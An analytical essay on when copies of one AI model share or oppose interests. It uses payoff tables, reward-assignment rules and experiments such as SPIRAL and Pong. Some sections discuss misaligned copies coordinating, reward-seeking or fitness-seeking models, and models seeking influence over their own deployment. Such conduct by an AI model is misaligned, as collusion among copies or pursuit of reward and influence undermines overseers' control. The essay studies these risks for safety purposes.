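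His most useful comparison is between a crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, and a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. If the crusader gets what he wants, everyone else in his world gets it too, so a second crusader is an ally, whereas two snobs may end up bidding for the same house.

### How much "I" covers

So far "I" has meant the instance. The equivalent assumption is safe for a person, but an AI system's "I" could refer to several things. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) is named after a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Kulveit lists, among other possible selves, the single conversation, all the conversations that run on one set of weights, and the model family that keeps its name and character through updates. He writes that what one gets from game theory "depends heavily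 on how you identify the players".

Kulveit suggests an experiment in which a person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence, with a point to a hand for each hit it lands. The scoring is self-regarding for each hand, but he found it hard to turn this into a real fight. He attributes this to how much information the part of the brain controlling one hand has about the other. It probably also matters that the person has no stake in which hand wins.

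Suppose that A and B are copies of one model, that each has the goal "I win", and that they meet in a contest for one prize. What follows depends on the scope of "I":

- *The present action.* Even A's own later moves fall outside "I", so A might take a small gain now at their expense.
- *The episode*, meaning one attempt at a task from start to finish. A's moves within the contest serve one goal, but B's attempt is a separate episode and B is a rival.
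- *The instance.* A's goal now extends over all the episodes that A runs, and B is still a rival.
- *All instances of the weights.* "I win" is true whichever copy wins. A and B are teammates, and their rivals are other models.
- *The model family.* The team also includes earlier and later versions.

In general, A and B share the goal "I win" when "I" covers exactly the same things in both goals. Parfit's remarks about time follow the same pattern. Under the Self-interest Theory, a person has the same aim at every moment, that his whole life go well, so his successive acts cannot defeat one another the way two people's acts can. Lewis, however, finds cases in which the subject has to be smaller than a whole life. An insomniac knows that he lies awake all through a certain night but not what time it is, and Lewis attributes this ignorance to a momentary slice of the man, such as the slice at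 3:49 a.m. An AI system whose goal concerned only its present action would be like a momentary slice that had its own goal.

Which of these scopes training tends to produce is an empirical question, and the wording of the reward doesn't answer it.

### Shared weights and shared reward

*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a post by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks when two *actions* belong to the same AI. It separates the following senses:

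- *Weights.* The actions come from one pretraining run or, more strictly, from exactly the same parameters.
- *Context.* The same text lies behind both actions.
- *Activations.* Both actions depend on the same internal computations.
- *Memory.* The processes behind the actions can read one store of notes.
- *Reward.* Training credits both actions with the same reward.
- *Role in training.* The actions come from situations with the same kind of incentive, as the turns of two debaters do and a judge's do not.

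Only shared reward directly gives two agents a common interest. The other senses concern what the agents know, how alike they are and how easily they could coordinate. The Redwood researchers suggest that models with a shared training history might have similar misaligned goals, which would incline them to work together. This worry is reasonable, but it applies only if the similar goals are agent-neutral, or if the "I" in those goals includes both models.

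According to a footnote in the post, the reward function may be the same in every episode, but the training update for one episode doesn't use the reward values from another.

The post's main example is a game in which one model plays a red, a blue and a green player. The three players have the same weights and even the same activations, but each has its own objective. Training adjusts the model's moves for each player according to that player's reward. All of red's moves therefore serve red's reward, and nothing directly encourages a red move to help green.

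Even with separate rewards at the output, the three players may not be fully separate competitors. Unless the developer prevents it, each colour's reward also adjusts the earlier layers of the network, which all three players share, so training pushes those layers to be useful to all of them.

Different models can also share one reward. For example, a developer could have Claude and GPT take turns writing and train them as though they were a single player. Two instances of GPT could also share a reward if each solved part of a mathematics problem and both were rewarded only when the combined work succeeded. However, this shared reward is a noisier signal than a score for each instance's contribution, so learning is less efficient. A developer who can measure individual contributions therefore has an engineering reason to give copies separate rewards.

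A comment under the post adds that all these senses describe the training set-up. It proposes another sense, *revealed identity*, which concerns whether an AI thinks of the other AI as itself and whether the two cooperate roughly as one would with oneself. Only observing the trained systems could establish this.

### Common wordings and what they imply

In the table below, "you" means whichever instance receives the reward. A and B are two instances of one model in matching positions, competing for one prize or, where the wording mentions a restaurant, for its last free table.

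| Wording of the reward | Whose outcomes it counts | Interests of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "You get 1 if you win." | The recipient's own | Opposed over who wins |
| "You get 1 if either of you wins." | Both instances' | Identical |
| "You each get the average of your two scores." | Both instances' | Identical |
| "You get your score plus half of the other's." | Both, with the recipient's weighted more | Opposed over who wins, with less at stake |
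| "You get your score minus the other's." | Both, with the other's counting against | Completely opposed |
| "You get 1 if any instance of your model wins." | Every copy's | Identical; opposed to those of other models |
| "You get 1 if Ana gets the table." | Ana's | Identical |
| "You get 1 if your user gets the table." | The user's | Identical if they have the same user, otherwise opposed |
| "You get 1 if you never lie." | The recipient's own conduct | Compatible, unless one of them has to lie |

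Many real instructions don't specify whose outcomes count. If a company tells two copies of a sales agent to "maximise sales", this could naturally mean each copy's own sales or the company's total. The analyst then has to check which figure the code uses to compute the reward.

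## Ranking the joint outcomes and classifying the game

Suppose an analyst reads the code for the two sales agents and finds that it scores each copy on its own sales. The reward is self-regarding, but the copies could still be rivals, partners or something in between. If they call the same customers, one copy's sale is the other's loss. But they might work in different cities under one brand, and then a customer whom one copy treats well may recommend the brand to a customer of the other. To learn how far their interests agree, the analyst has to rank the joint outcomes for each copy.

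The five environments below all use the rule "maximise your own points". A and B are instances of the same model in matching positions, so every game is symmetric.

### One rule in five environments

*Lane choice* is the game of the two drivers on a road without rules.

| | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|
| **A left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two self-regarding rewards coincide in every cell.

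In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B stag | B hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters rank the shared stag first. They disagree only about the two outcomes in which one of them hunts the stag alone, since each would rather be the one with the hare. Hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are both equilibria. In the first, neither hunter gains by switching to hares, and in the second, a hunter who switched to the stag would get 0. A does better on average by hunting the stag only if the chance that B will do the same is above three-quarters, because a shared stag is worth 4 points to A and a hare is worth 3.

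The *public goods game* is a standard experiment in economics. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play it for 20 rounds at a time. In their two-player version, each player receives 10 points per round and puts some of them into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes *c* points, when the two contributions add up to *T*, ends the round with (10 − *c*) + 1.6*T*/2. If A contributes 8 and B contributes 2, the pool of 10 grows to 16 and each gets 8 back, so A finishes with 10 points and B with 16. If players can contribute only everything or nothing, one round looks like this:

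| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 16, 16 | 8, 18 |
| **A withholds** | 18, 8 | 10, 10 |

A gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so it does better by withholding no matter what B does. The same is true of B. A ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as withholding alone, both contributing, both withholding, and contributing alone, which is the order that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma.

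The dilemma depends on the multiplier. Long and Teplica note that contributing nothing is the equilibrium when the multiplier is smaller than the number of players. If the experimenter raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, each contributed point would return 1.25 points to its contributor, so even an agent that cared only about its own payoff would contribute. Two contributors would get 25 points each, while a lone contributor would get 12.5 and the other player 22.5.

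In *Chicken*, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| **A drives on** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

The ranking differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma at the bottom. In the public goods game, the worst outcome for A is to contribute alone, but in Chicken it is the crash, which is also the worst outcome for B. A therefore wants to drive on if B will swerve, and to swerve if B will drive on. There are two equilibria without randomising, one for each driver who might give way, and each driver prefers the one in which the other does. (What two identical agents should do here is a separate problem, since they may be unable to choose differently.)

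The last environment, with *one indivisible prize* worth 1 point, is the constant-sum version of the prize game.

| | B waits | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| **A claims** | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

Here B's ranking is A's ranking upside down.

One self-regarding rule has now produced a team, three mixed-motive games and a pair of complete opponents.

### Pooling the points

We can also hold the environment fixed and change the rule. If each player in the public goods game receives the sum of both players' points, the table becomes:

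| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 32, 32 | 26, 26 |
| **A withholds** | 26, 26 | 20, 20 |

Contributing now adds 6 to A's reward whatever B does, because the pool turns 10 points into 16. The game is no longer a dilemma, although the players, actions and multiplier have not changed.

Cooperation in this game doesn't require complete pooling. A player who contributes a point loses 0.2 on balance and gives the other player 0.8. If each player receives its own points plus a fraction α of the other's, contributing increases a player's reward when 0.8α exceeds 0.2, or α is above ¼. A developer who only wants cooperation in this environment can therefore get it without giving the agents a common interest.

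Pooling helps less in the Stag Hunt. The summed payoffs are 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they mismatch, so both original equilibria remain and the hunters can still settle on hunting hare. Pooling does make hunting stag less risky, so A should hunt stag if the probability that B will is above ⅜, compared with ¾ under the self-regarding rule.

In Chicken, the pooled rewards are 6 if both drivers swerve, 8 if exactly one does, and 0 if they crash. The drivers no longer care which of them swerves, but they still have to make sure that only one does. In both games, pooling turns a mixed-motive problem into a coordination problem, which the agents can still fail to solve.

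### Three definitions of common interest

The strictest definition of common interest requires the equal payoffs of a common-payoff game. Lane choice satisfies it.

A weaker definition requires only equal rankings. The definitions that Hammond and colleagues and Dafoe and colleagues use both come to this.

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) uses *common interests* for a still weaker condition. A two-player game meets it if one pair of payoffs is strictly better for both players than every other pair, however each player ranks the rest.

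Any game with equal payoffs also has equal rankings, and any game with equal rankings has a payoff pair that is best for both players. The Stag Hunt has such a pair without having equal rankings, since each hunter's highest payoff is 4 and they can only get it together. The hunters therefore have common interests under Aumann and Sorin's definition but mixed motives under Hammond and colleagues'. The public goods game, Chicken and the prize game fail all three definitions, because in each a player gets its highest payoff at an outcome where the other does worse. With a multiplier of 2.5, however, the public goods game meets Aumann and Sorin's definition but still fails the other two.

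Equal rankings are the right test of the inference from "same reward function" to "same interests", because a claim that two agents want the same things should cover every outcome they might face. But the weakest definition still captures a real difference in how agents can escape bad outcomes.

Aumann and Sorin start from a game in which both players get 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. The players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, yet if each expects the other to choose the second action, both will choose it and get 1. Repeating the game doesn't rule this out. According to Aumann and Sorin, doubt and mistrust can keep players from the better outcome even in a game like this.

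Aumann and Sorin then looked for conditions that would force the players out of the worse equilibrium. Suppose that the game repeats many times and that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton, a fixed program that remembers only the last few moves and may repeat a single action forever. Player A can pose as an automaton that always plays the good action. Player B will try to work out what kind of automaton A is, and will then do best by playing the good action too. Aumann and Sorin proved that under these conditions, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise gives both of them close to the best payoff.

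The proof depends on the automaton's short memory. If the automaton could remember moves indefinitely, one experimental move by B might bring endless punishment, which would deter B from experimenting. The result also fails if the players randomise. So even players who agree completely about the best outcome reliably cooperate only under quite narrow conditions.

A player who stubbornly insists on their favourite outcome helps the other player if they agree about which outcome is best, but hurts them if they don't. In the *Battle of the Sexes*, two people want to meet but prefer different places, and each gets 2 from meeting at their favourite place and 1 from meeting at the other's. Each can try to make the other give in by posing as an automaton that always goes to its own favourite. They can't both succeed, and Aumann and Sorin show that the repeated game then has no equilibrium without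 randomising.

### Agreeing on outcomes and disagreeing on gambles

Two agents can rank every outcome alike and still disagree about which risks to take. Suppose A and B share a van, and each earns points for its own goods that arrive. Each gets 10 points for a full delivery and 0 for a failed one. After a partial delivery, A gets 9 and B gets 1, because most of the goods that arrive are A's. Both rank a full delivery above a partial one and a partial one above a failed one.

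Now the agents must choose between two roads. The slow road guarantees a partial delivery, while the fast road gives an even chance of a full delivery or none. The slow road is worth 9 points to A and 1 to B, and the fast road is worth an average of 5 to each. A therefore prefers the slow road, and B prefers the fast one.

The agents will agree about all such gambles if B's payoffs are A's multiplied by a positive number, with or without a constant added. Matching rankings alone do not guarantee this agreement.

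This problem can arise when the copies have different roles, as A and B do in the van, but not when their positions match, because in a symmetric game equal rankings imply equal payoffs. The analyst should therefore include risky options in the list of outcomes, each valued at its average payoff, along with the results the agents might end up with.

### Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part

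So far the analyst can say whether two agents have a common interest but not how much of one they have. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that any two-player game is the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game. If A gets *a* and B gets *b* in some cell, then:

- the shared part gives each of them (*a* + *b*)/2;
- the opposed part gives A (*a* − *b*)/2 and gives B the same amount with the sign reversed.

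Their example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, who each choose between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $300 and $100. If only the second went to the airport, they would make $600 and $80, raising the total from $400 to $680. Those payoffs split into a shared part of $340 each and an opposed part of $260, which is added to the first vendor's share and subtracted from the second's.

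Kalai and Kalai use the split to say what the vendors should settle on if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. The vendors choose the best cell of the shared part, which gives them $340 each. They then adjust for bargaining strength by what each could secure if the opposed part were played on its own, which is $100 in the first vendor's favour. This gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. To reach these amounts, the first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

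Neither of two copies in matching positions has an advantage in the opposed part, so they would split the largest total evenly. Each would get 16 in the public goods game and 4 in Chicken. In Chicken, they can reach this split if one driver swerves and the other gives 2 points to the one that swerved.

The method has limits that matter for AI agents. As Kalai and Kalai say, it requires side payments and players who care only about average payoffs. It also adds A's points to B's, which makes sense only if the points are on one scale. Multiplying B's rewards by ten would leave B's ranking unchanged but alter the split. This is less of a problem for copies under one reward function, since the function scores both in the same units.

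In the public goods game, A's contribution raises the shared part by 3 and lowers A's side of the opposed part by 5, which leaves A 2 points worse off. Pooling the points removes the loss of 5 and keeps the gain of 3. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), a longer treatment, presents the shared part as the component in which interests are fully aligned. The analyst can therefore also read it as the game the agents would play if each received the average of their points.

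The table below gives both parts for the five environments. Each list goes through the cells from left to right, top row first, and the opposed part is shown for A. The last column gives the correlation between A's and B's payoffs across the four equally weighted cells. It ranges from 1, when the payoffs rise and fall in proportion, to −1, when one falls in proportion as the other rises.

| Environment | Shared part | Opposed part | Correlation |
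|---|---|---|---|
| Lane choice | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 1½, 1½, 3 | 0, −1½, 1½, 0 | 0 |
| Public goods | 16, 13, 13, 10 | 0, −5, 5, 0 | −0.47 |
| Chicken | 3, 4, 4, 0 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | 0.15 |
| One prize | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0, −½, ½, 0 | −1 |

In a symmetric game, the correlation is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the variance of the shared part over the cells and *O* is the variance of the opposed part. In the public goods game, *S* is 4.5 and *O* is 12.5, so the correlation is −8/17, or about −0.47. In the Stag Hunt, the two variances are equal, so the correlation is zero.

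### Why correlation does not track the difficulty of cooperating

In the table, cooperation does not consistently get easier as the correlation rises. Chicken has a higher correlation than the Stag Hunt, but two drivers who both plan to swerve each have a reason to drive on, while two stag hunters who trust each other have no reason to change what they do. Even in lane choice, where the correlation is perfect, two drivers who pick sides at random will fail half the time.

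Much of Chicken's correlation comes from the crash, which is bad for both drivers. If a crash gave each driver −10 points instead of 0, the correlation would rise from 0.15 to 0.89. The drivers' interests would look nearly identical, but they would disagree just as much about who should swerve, because the driver who swerves would still get 2 points and the other 6.

An agent choosing an action compares its own payoffs for a given action by the other agent, so A compares the cells within one column. The correlation between the two agents' payoffs reflects all the differences across the table, including those between columns, which A can't affect because B chooses the column.

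*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a more worrying example, based on the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality is the lower of the two numbers, and the humans who use it care only about that. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus. The agent that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4 and the other gets none, but if the numbers match, each gets 2.

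If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if A drops to 6, it gets 10, because it loses 1 point of quality and gains 2 points of bonus. B then does best by going to 5, and A by going to 4. The same calculation applies at every step until both reach 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would end up there if they were based only on the learner's own payoff.

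They call the agents almost perfectly aligned because the two payoffs in any cell are close to each other and to the overall quality, never more than 4 apart. But the correlation between the two agents' payoffs across the table is only about 0.004. A bonus of 4 is also large on a scale that stops at 7, so one could argue that these agents were never close to aligned.

The correlation still fails as a measure despite that reply. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels can bring the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the bonus stays at 4, the correlation rises to about 0.99. An agent that undercuts by one step still loses 1 point and gains 2, so the only equilibrium is still for both agents to choose 0, where each gets 2 points instead of a possible 102.

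Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on how the bonus compares with a single step. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4, an agent that undercut would lose 1 and gain ½, so two agents that both chose 7 would stay there. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour should therefore look for the small change in an agent's action that most increases its reward, and then ask what happens when the other agent does the same. Pooling the rewards also works here. Because the bonuses always add up to 4, neither agent then gains by undercutting, and choosing the highest quality is never worse than choosing a lower one.

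### Failures on the borderline

Hammond and colleagues' definitions of miscoordination and conflict give an odd result in the Stag Hunt. The hunters rank the outcomes differently, so the game is mixed-motive. If both hunt hares, they get 3 each when they could have had 4 each, so the outcome is off the frontier and counts as conflict.

Yet neither hunter stood to gain from the other's loss. A hare is worth 3 points to A whether B catches one too or comes home with nothing, and A's only reason to prefer it is fear that B won't go for the stag. Hammond and colleagues say that miscoordination can also occur where agents have substantial common interest without identical objectives. I think "miscoordination" is the better label for this table, but that is a judgement about why the hunters failed, which the rankings alone don't settle.

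A small change to the environment weakens the case. Suppose a lone hare hunter gets 3½, because nobody else is chasing the hares. Hunting the stag together is still the best outcome for each hunter. But a hunter who has decided on hares now gains half a point if the other goes for the stag, and so has a motive to promise to hunt the stag and then hunt hares instead.

The public goods game produces the opposite oddity. If both players withhold, the outcome counts as conflict. If A contributes and B withholds, A gets 8 and B gets 18. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, like a lone claim in the prize game, so it doesn't count as conflict. Yet A is worse off than if both had withheld, and their total is 6 points lower than it could have been. An analyst who counts only conflicts in a log would record an improvement when the copies went from both withholding to one exploiting the other.

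Whether the exploitation outcome is on the frontier depends on what other outcomes the agents could have reached. If they can transfer points, they could both contribute, collect 32 in total and give 18 to B. A would then have 14 instead of 8, and B would still have 18. The exploitation outcome is therefore not on the frontier when transfers are possible, so it counts as conflict.

Chicken is similarly sensitive. If both drivers swerve, they get 3 each, and no other cell is better for one without being worse for the other. But Kalai and Kalai note that players who randomise jointly can reach any average of the payoff pairs. If the drivers toss one coin to decide who swerves, each gets 4 on average. So by this definition, two drivers who both swerve are in conflict only if they could have tossed a coin beforehand.

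Transfers can create a common interest even where the rankings are exactly opposed. Dafoe and colleagues observe that this is possible when the payoffs are not perfectly negatively correlated and one agent can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other. In a simple game from Kalai and Kalai, one player can either decline, which leaves both with nothing, or give up $1 so that the other gains $3. The two rank these outcomes in opposite order. If the second player can pay the first $2 to do so, each ends up $1 ahead, which both prefer to nothing. The list of joint outcomes should therefore include payments and shared coin tosses if the agents can make them, and leave them out otherwise.

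Neither a coin toss nor a payment helps in the game with one prize. A coin toss changes who is likely to win, and a payment moves part of the prize from one instance to the other, but the total is always 1 and every outcome remains on the frontier. Where cooperation is the aim, Hammond and colleagues leave such games out of their classification, because an agent can gain only if others lose the same amount.

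## Checking how training assigns reward and what the model treats as its own

A payoff table shows what each instance stands to gain, but not how a trained instance will behave. Its behavior depends on which rewards the training procedure applies to which instance's actions. It also depends on which goal the network ends up pursuing, because many different goals can earn the same rewards in training.

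### One network, three ways of assigning reward

Developers often train language models by *policy gradient*. The model produces a response, and the procedure computes the response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward in that situation. The procedure then changes the weights to make the response more likely in that context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

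Take the model that plays a red, a blue and a green player in one game. Suppose that each colour has been winning a third of the time. In one game, red clears a path for green, and green wins. The effect on red's move depends on the reward rule:

| Rule for red | Red's reward | Red's average | Advantage of red's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: 1 if red wins | 0 | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| Team: 1 if red or green wins | 1 | ⅔ | +⅓ |
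| Opposed: minus green's reward | −1 | −⅓ | −⅔ |

The weights, the move and the final position are the same in every row. Training makes red more likely to help green under the team rule and less likely under the other two.

Under the individual rule, red loses equally whether green or blue wins, so it has no special reason to hinder green. Under the opposed rule, red's reward depends only on whether green loses, so red does as well when blue wins as when red itself wins.

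An analyst who has the training code can check which rule it uses to assign reward. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* suggests that a developer could implement separate rewards by having the network predict three future rewards, one for each colour. Separate predictions like these are a strong hint that the colours don't share a reward.

Separate rewards produce separate behaviour only if the model can tell which player it is. If it can't distinguish red's prompts from green's, it has to learn one way of playing for both.

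### Why shared weights do not pool the rewards

Training that scores each copy separately may not improve the copies' joint result, even though every update changes the weights that all the copies use. The prize game from the first section is an example.

Suppose A and B run the same weights in matching contexts, so each claims the prize with the same probability *p*. When *p* is ½, claiming instead of waiting raises A's expected reward by ⅜, from ¼ to ⅝, and lowers B's by ⅝, from ¾ to ⅛.

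If training credits each action only with the reward of the instance that took it, it counts the gain of ⅜ but not the loss of ⅝, so claiming becomes more likely. A's own gain from claiming is ½ − ¼*p*, which is positive for every *p*, so this continues until both copies always claim and each gets ¼.

If training credits A's action with the sum of both rewards, claiming scores ⅜ − ⅝, or −¼, so training makes claiming less likely. The copies end up waiting and get ½ each.

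The average reward of two copies that both claim with probability *p* is ½ − ¼*p*². Individual scoring therefore pushes the shared weights toward a lower average reward, because each update is computed as if the other copy were part of the environment, even though the update will change that copy too.

Developers also shape a model's behaviour when they choose which trained version to keep. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one whose copies have the highest average score, that choice favours versions that wait, even if every update within each run favoured claiming. An analyst should ask how the developer chose the final model as well as how the training code computed rewards.

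### Pong and apples

Two experiments from the 2010s show how much reward assignment can matter when the learners' design stays fixed. In both, the agents had the same design, but each had its own network rather than sharing weights.

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two networks to play the video game Pong against each other. Whoever missed the ball always received −1. The experimenters varied the reward for the player who scored from +1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which penalises both players equally whenever the ball goes out.

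The split into a shared and an opposed part applies here. If scoring earns ρ, the shared part of a point is (ρ − 1)/2 for each player, and the opposed part is (ρ + 1)/2 in the scorer's favour. The preprint, which Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) released under the same title, gives the average number of times the players hit the ball before somebody missed:

| Reward for scoring | Shared part | Opposed part | Hits per point |
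|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.15 |
| 0 | −½ | ½ | 4.31 |
| −½ | −¾ | ¼ | 6.20 |
| −¾ | −⅞ | ⅛ | 409.50 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 654.66 |

The two large averages are very uncertain, with standard deviations above 500 across ten games, because the agents only sometimes found a way to keep the ball going. When they did, both moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across.

The change is abrupt. At a scoring reward of −½, the shared part of each point's reward is three times the opposed part, yet the agents kept the ball in play no longer than fully competitive agents did. Whenever the reward for scoring is below zero, both players do best if the ball never goes out, since every point gives both of them a negative reward. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that an agent may still compete for the smaller penalty if it expects one of them to miss soon. This resembles the Stag Hunt,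 where a hunter who doubts that the other will help catch the stag hunts a hare instead.

The published version rescales the rewards so that the training signal is equally strong at every setting. The jump at −¾ remains, so it is probably not just an effect of stronger penalties.

The fully cooperative agents also learned to avoid serving. Their reward could only fall once the ball was in play, so they had a common interest in not playing. They waited until a random button press restarted the game, which took about 400 frames, compared with about 114 for the competing agents.

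In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied two agents gathering apples in a small grid world. Each agent received a reward of 1 for every apple it collected. It could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward, so its only use was to leave more apples for the shooter.

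The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. They fired less when apples were plentiful, and had no reason to fire when apples were very plentiful, because one agent couldn't pick them all. The reward rule was the same throughout and included no term for the other agent, so an analyst who read only the rule could not have predicted the shooting.

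In their second game, two wolves hunt prey, and each wolf close enough to a capture receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The reward is pooled, but only at short range. The wolves hunted together more when the experimenters widened that range or raised the bonus for a joint capture.

Leibo and colleagues also compared network sizes while keeping each game's rewards the same. Larger, more capable networks were more aggressive in the apple game but cooperated more in the wolf game. They attribute both results to larger networks being better at learning difficult behaviour, since aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

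"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" describes a way to estimate a payoff table when the environment is too complicated to write one out. The researchers trained some agents where apples were plentiful and treated them as cooperators, and trained others where apples were scarce and treated them as defectors. They then matched agents from the two groups in every combination and put the average rewards into a two-by-two table. Where the result was a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a table covers only the behaviours the researchers sampled, so it can miss a better joint outcome that no agent learned.

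### One language model on both sides of a game

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, so the opponents were copies of each other. The winner receives 1, the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0. The system prompt specifies which player the model is, and training credits each move with the reward of the player who made it.

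Liu and colleagues keep a separate average reward for each side of each game. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. After subtracting these averages, a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, so the model gets less credit for wins that come from moving first. Without the separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests fell. Liu and colleagues say that optimising one model for opposed objectives can make training unstable.

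Even the negotiation game is zero-sum under this reward. The two players' rewards always add up to 0, so a deal that leaves both players with more than they started with can't raise both rewards. In training, the copies therefore had nothing to gain from agreeing with each other, although the word "negotiation" might suggest mixed motives.

As in the prize game, the averages don't show the rivalry. The model won 52.3% of games early in training and 50.9% late in training against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. By contrast, a model trained to beat a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games against it to winning 62.5%.

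Developers can have good reasons to train copies of a model against each other even if they don't want the copies to be rivals. Training on the three games raised one small model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Tampuu and colleagues found a similar advantage in Pong, where an agent trained against another learner beat one trained against the game's built-in opponent by an average of 21 points to 2. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on the *SPIRAL* set-up and keeps its shared network and opposed rewards.

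The model learned to win from either position, which is consistent with the agent-relative goal "I win" but also with having no goal beyond playing each position well. None of these results shows what it would do if it met a copy of itself outside a game.

Sharing weights can help agents in other ways. *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* (2022) found that agents with shared weights learned to play Pong robustly once each received a label identifying which player it was. In team games, the paper attributes some failures of cooperation to teammates not sharing weights. Those teammates were already on the same side, so sharing would have helped them coordinate, but this isn't evidence that sharing turns rivals into teammates.

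A developer could turn the *SPIRAL* set-up into training with a team reward just by giving both players the same score instead of opposite scores. Liu and colleagues mention cooperative games as a next step. A more natural case for language models at work is a large task that one instance divides among several others, with a single reward for the finished result. Finding out whether such training teaches a model to treat its copies as part of itself requires examining the trained model, not just the reward.

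### What a reward-seeking model would count as its own

Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to high reward, but several patterns may lead to equally high reward. Redwood Research argues that the outcome then also depends on "implicit priors", meaning how likely each pattern is apart from its reward. For example, a simple goal may be easier for a network to learn than a complicated one.

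A model might learn to follow instructions, in which case the interests of two copies depend on their instructions regardless of the reward used in training, as with the restaurant assistants. It might instead learn an agent-neutral goal, such as getting a certain program to work, which every copy would share. Or it might become a *reward-seeker*, a model that pursues reward itself.

It is crucial to know whose reward a reward-seeker cares about. An *on-episode* reward-seeker cares only about reward in the current episode, while a *beyond-episode* reward-seeker cares about reward for a wider self, such as every instance that runs on its weights.

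Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If a model writes code and then reviews it for a separate reward, the writing and the review are different episodes. If several instances contribute to one result and receive one reward for it, their work is a single episode. So two copies of an on-episode reward-seeker have a common interest under a team reward, but not under separate rewards unless their environment happens to give them one.

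The same post places reward-seekers in a broader family of *fitness-seekers*, models that pursue success in training or something close to it. Some fitness-seekers identify with something even narrower than a whole episode. In policy gradient training, an action's *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow it, often with later rewards counting for less. A model could, for example, care only about the return on its current action.

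Suppose each step of delay halves the weight of a reward. An action whose only reward is 1 point now has a return of 1, and an action whose only reward is 1½ points at the next step has a return of ¾. A model that cares about its present return takes the 1 point, while a model that cares about total reward over the episode waits for the 1½.

If a single reward arrives at the end and doesn't lose value with delay, as is standard for language models, the two goals lead to the same behaviour. An analyst then can't tell from the reward history which goal the model has.

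Another type of fitness-seeking AI seeks influence over how the model behaves once it is in use, even if it gets somewhat less reward. Copies with this goal might all gain influence if a developer deploys the model and lose it if the developer withdraws the model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* still describes them as fairly selfish, because each seeks influence for its own current pattern of thought.

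The table below shows how these goals combine with two ways of assigning reward. Even when copies have "separate goals", one copy's success may help another.

| What the model pursues | Two copies with one team reward | Two copies with individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Common goal | Separate goals |
| Reward for all copies of its weights | Common goal | Common goal |
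| The task in its instructions | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions |
| An agent-neutral goal | Common goal | Common goal |

Redwood Research concludes that fitness-seeking instances generally don't share a common goal, and expects one reward-seeking instance to report another's misbehaviour if reporting earns a reward. In the usual picture of a misaligned AI, by contrast, every copy works towards one end. Redwood warns that this selfishness may not last, because instances can influence one another during deployment and their motives may change. It also considers it far from certain that training will produce fitness-seekers at all.

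### When helping another copy costs reward

Training can discourage a model from caring about other copies' rewards, but only if its episodes affect one another. Suppose two instances, A and B, each write a module for the same software project. If they work separately, A's module has an 80% chance of passing its tests and B's has a 30% chance. If A spends some of its time helping B, the chances become 60% and 90%.

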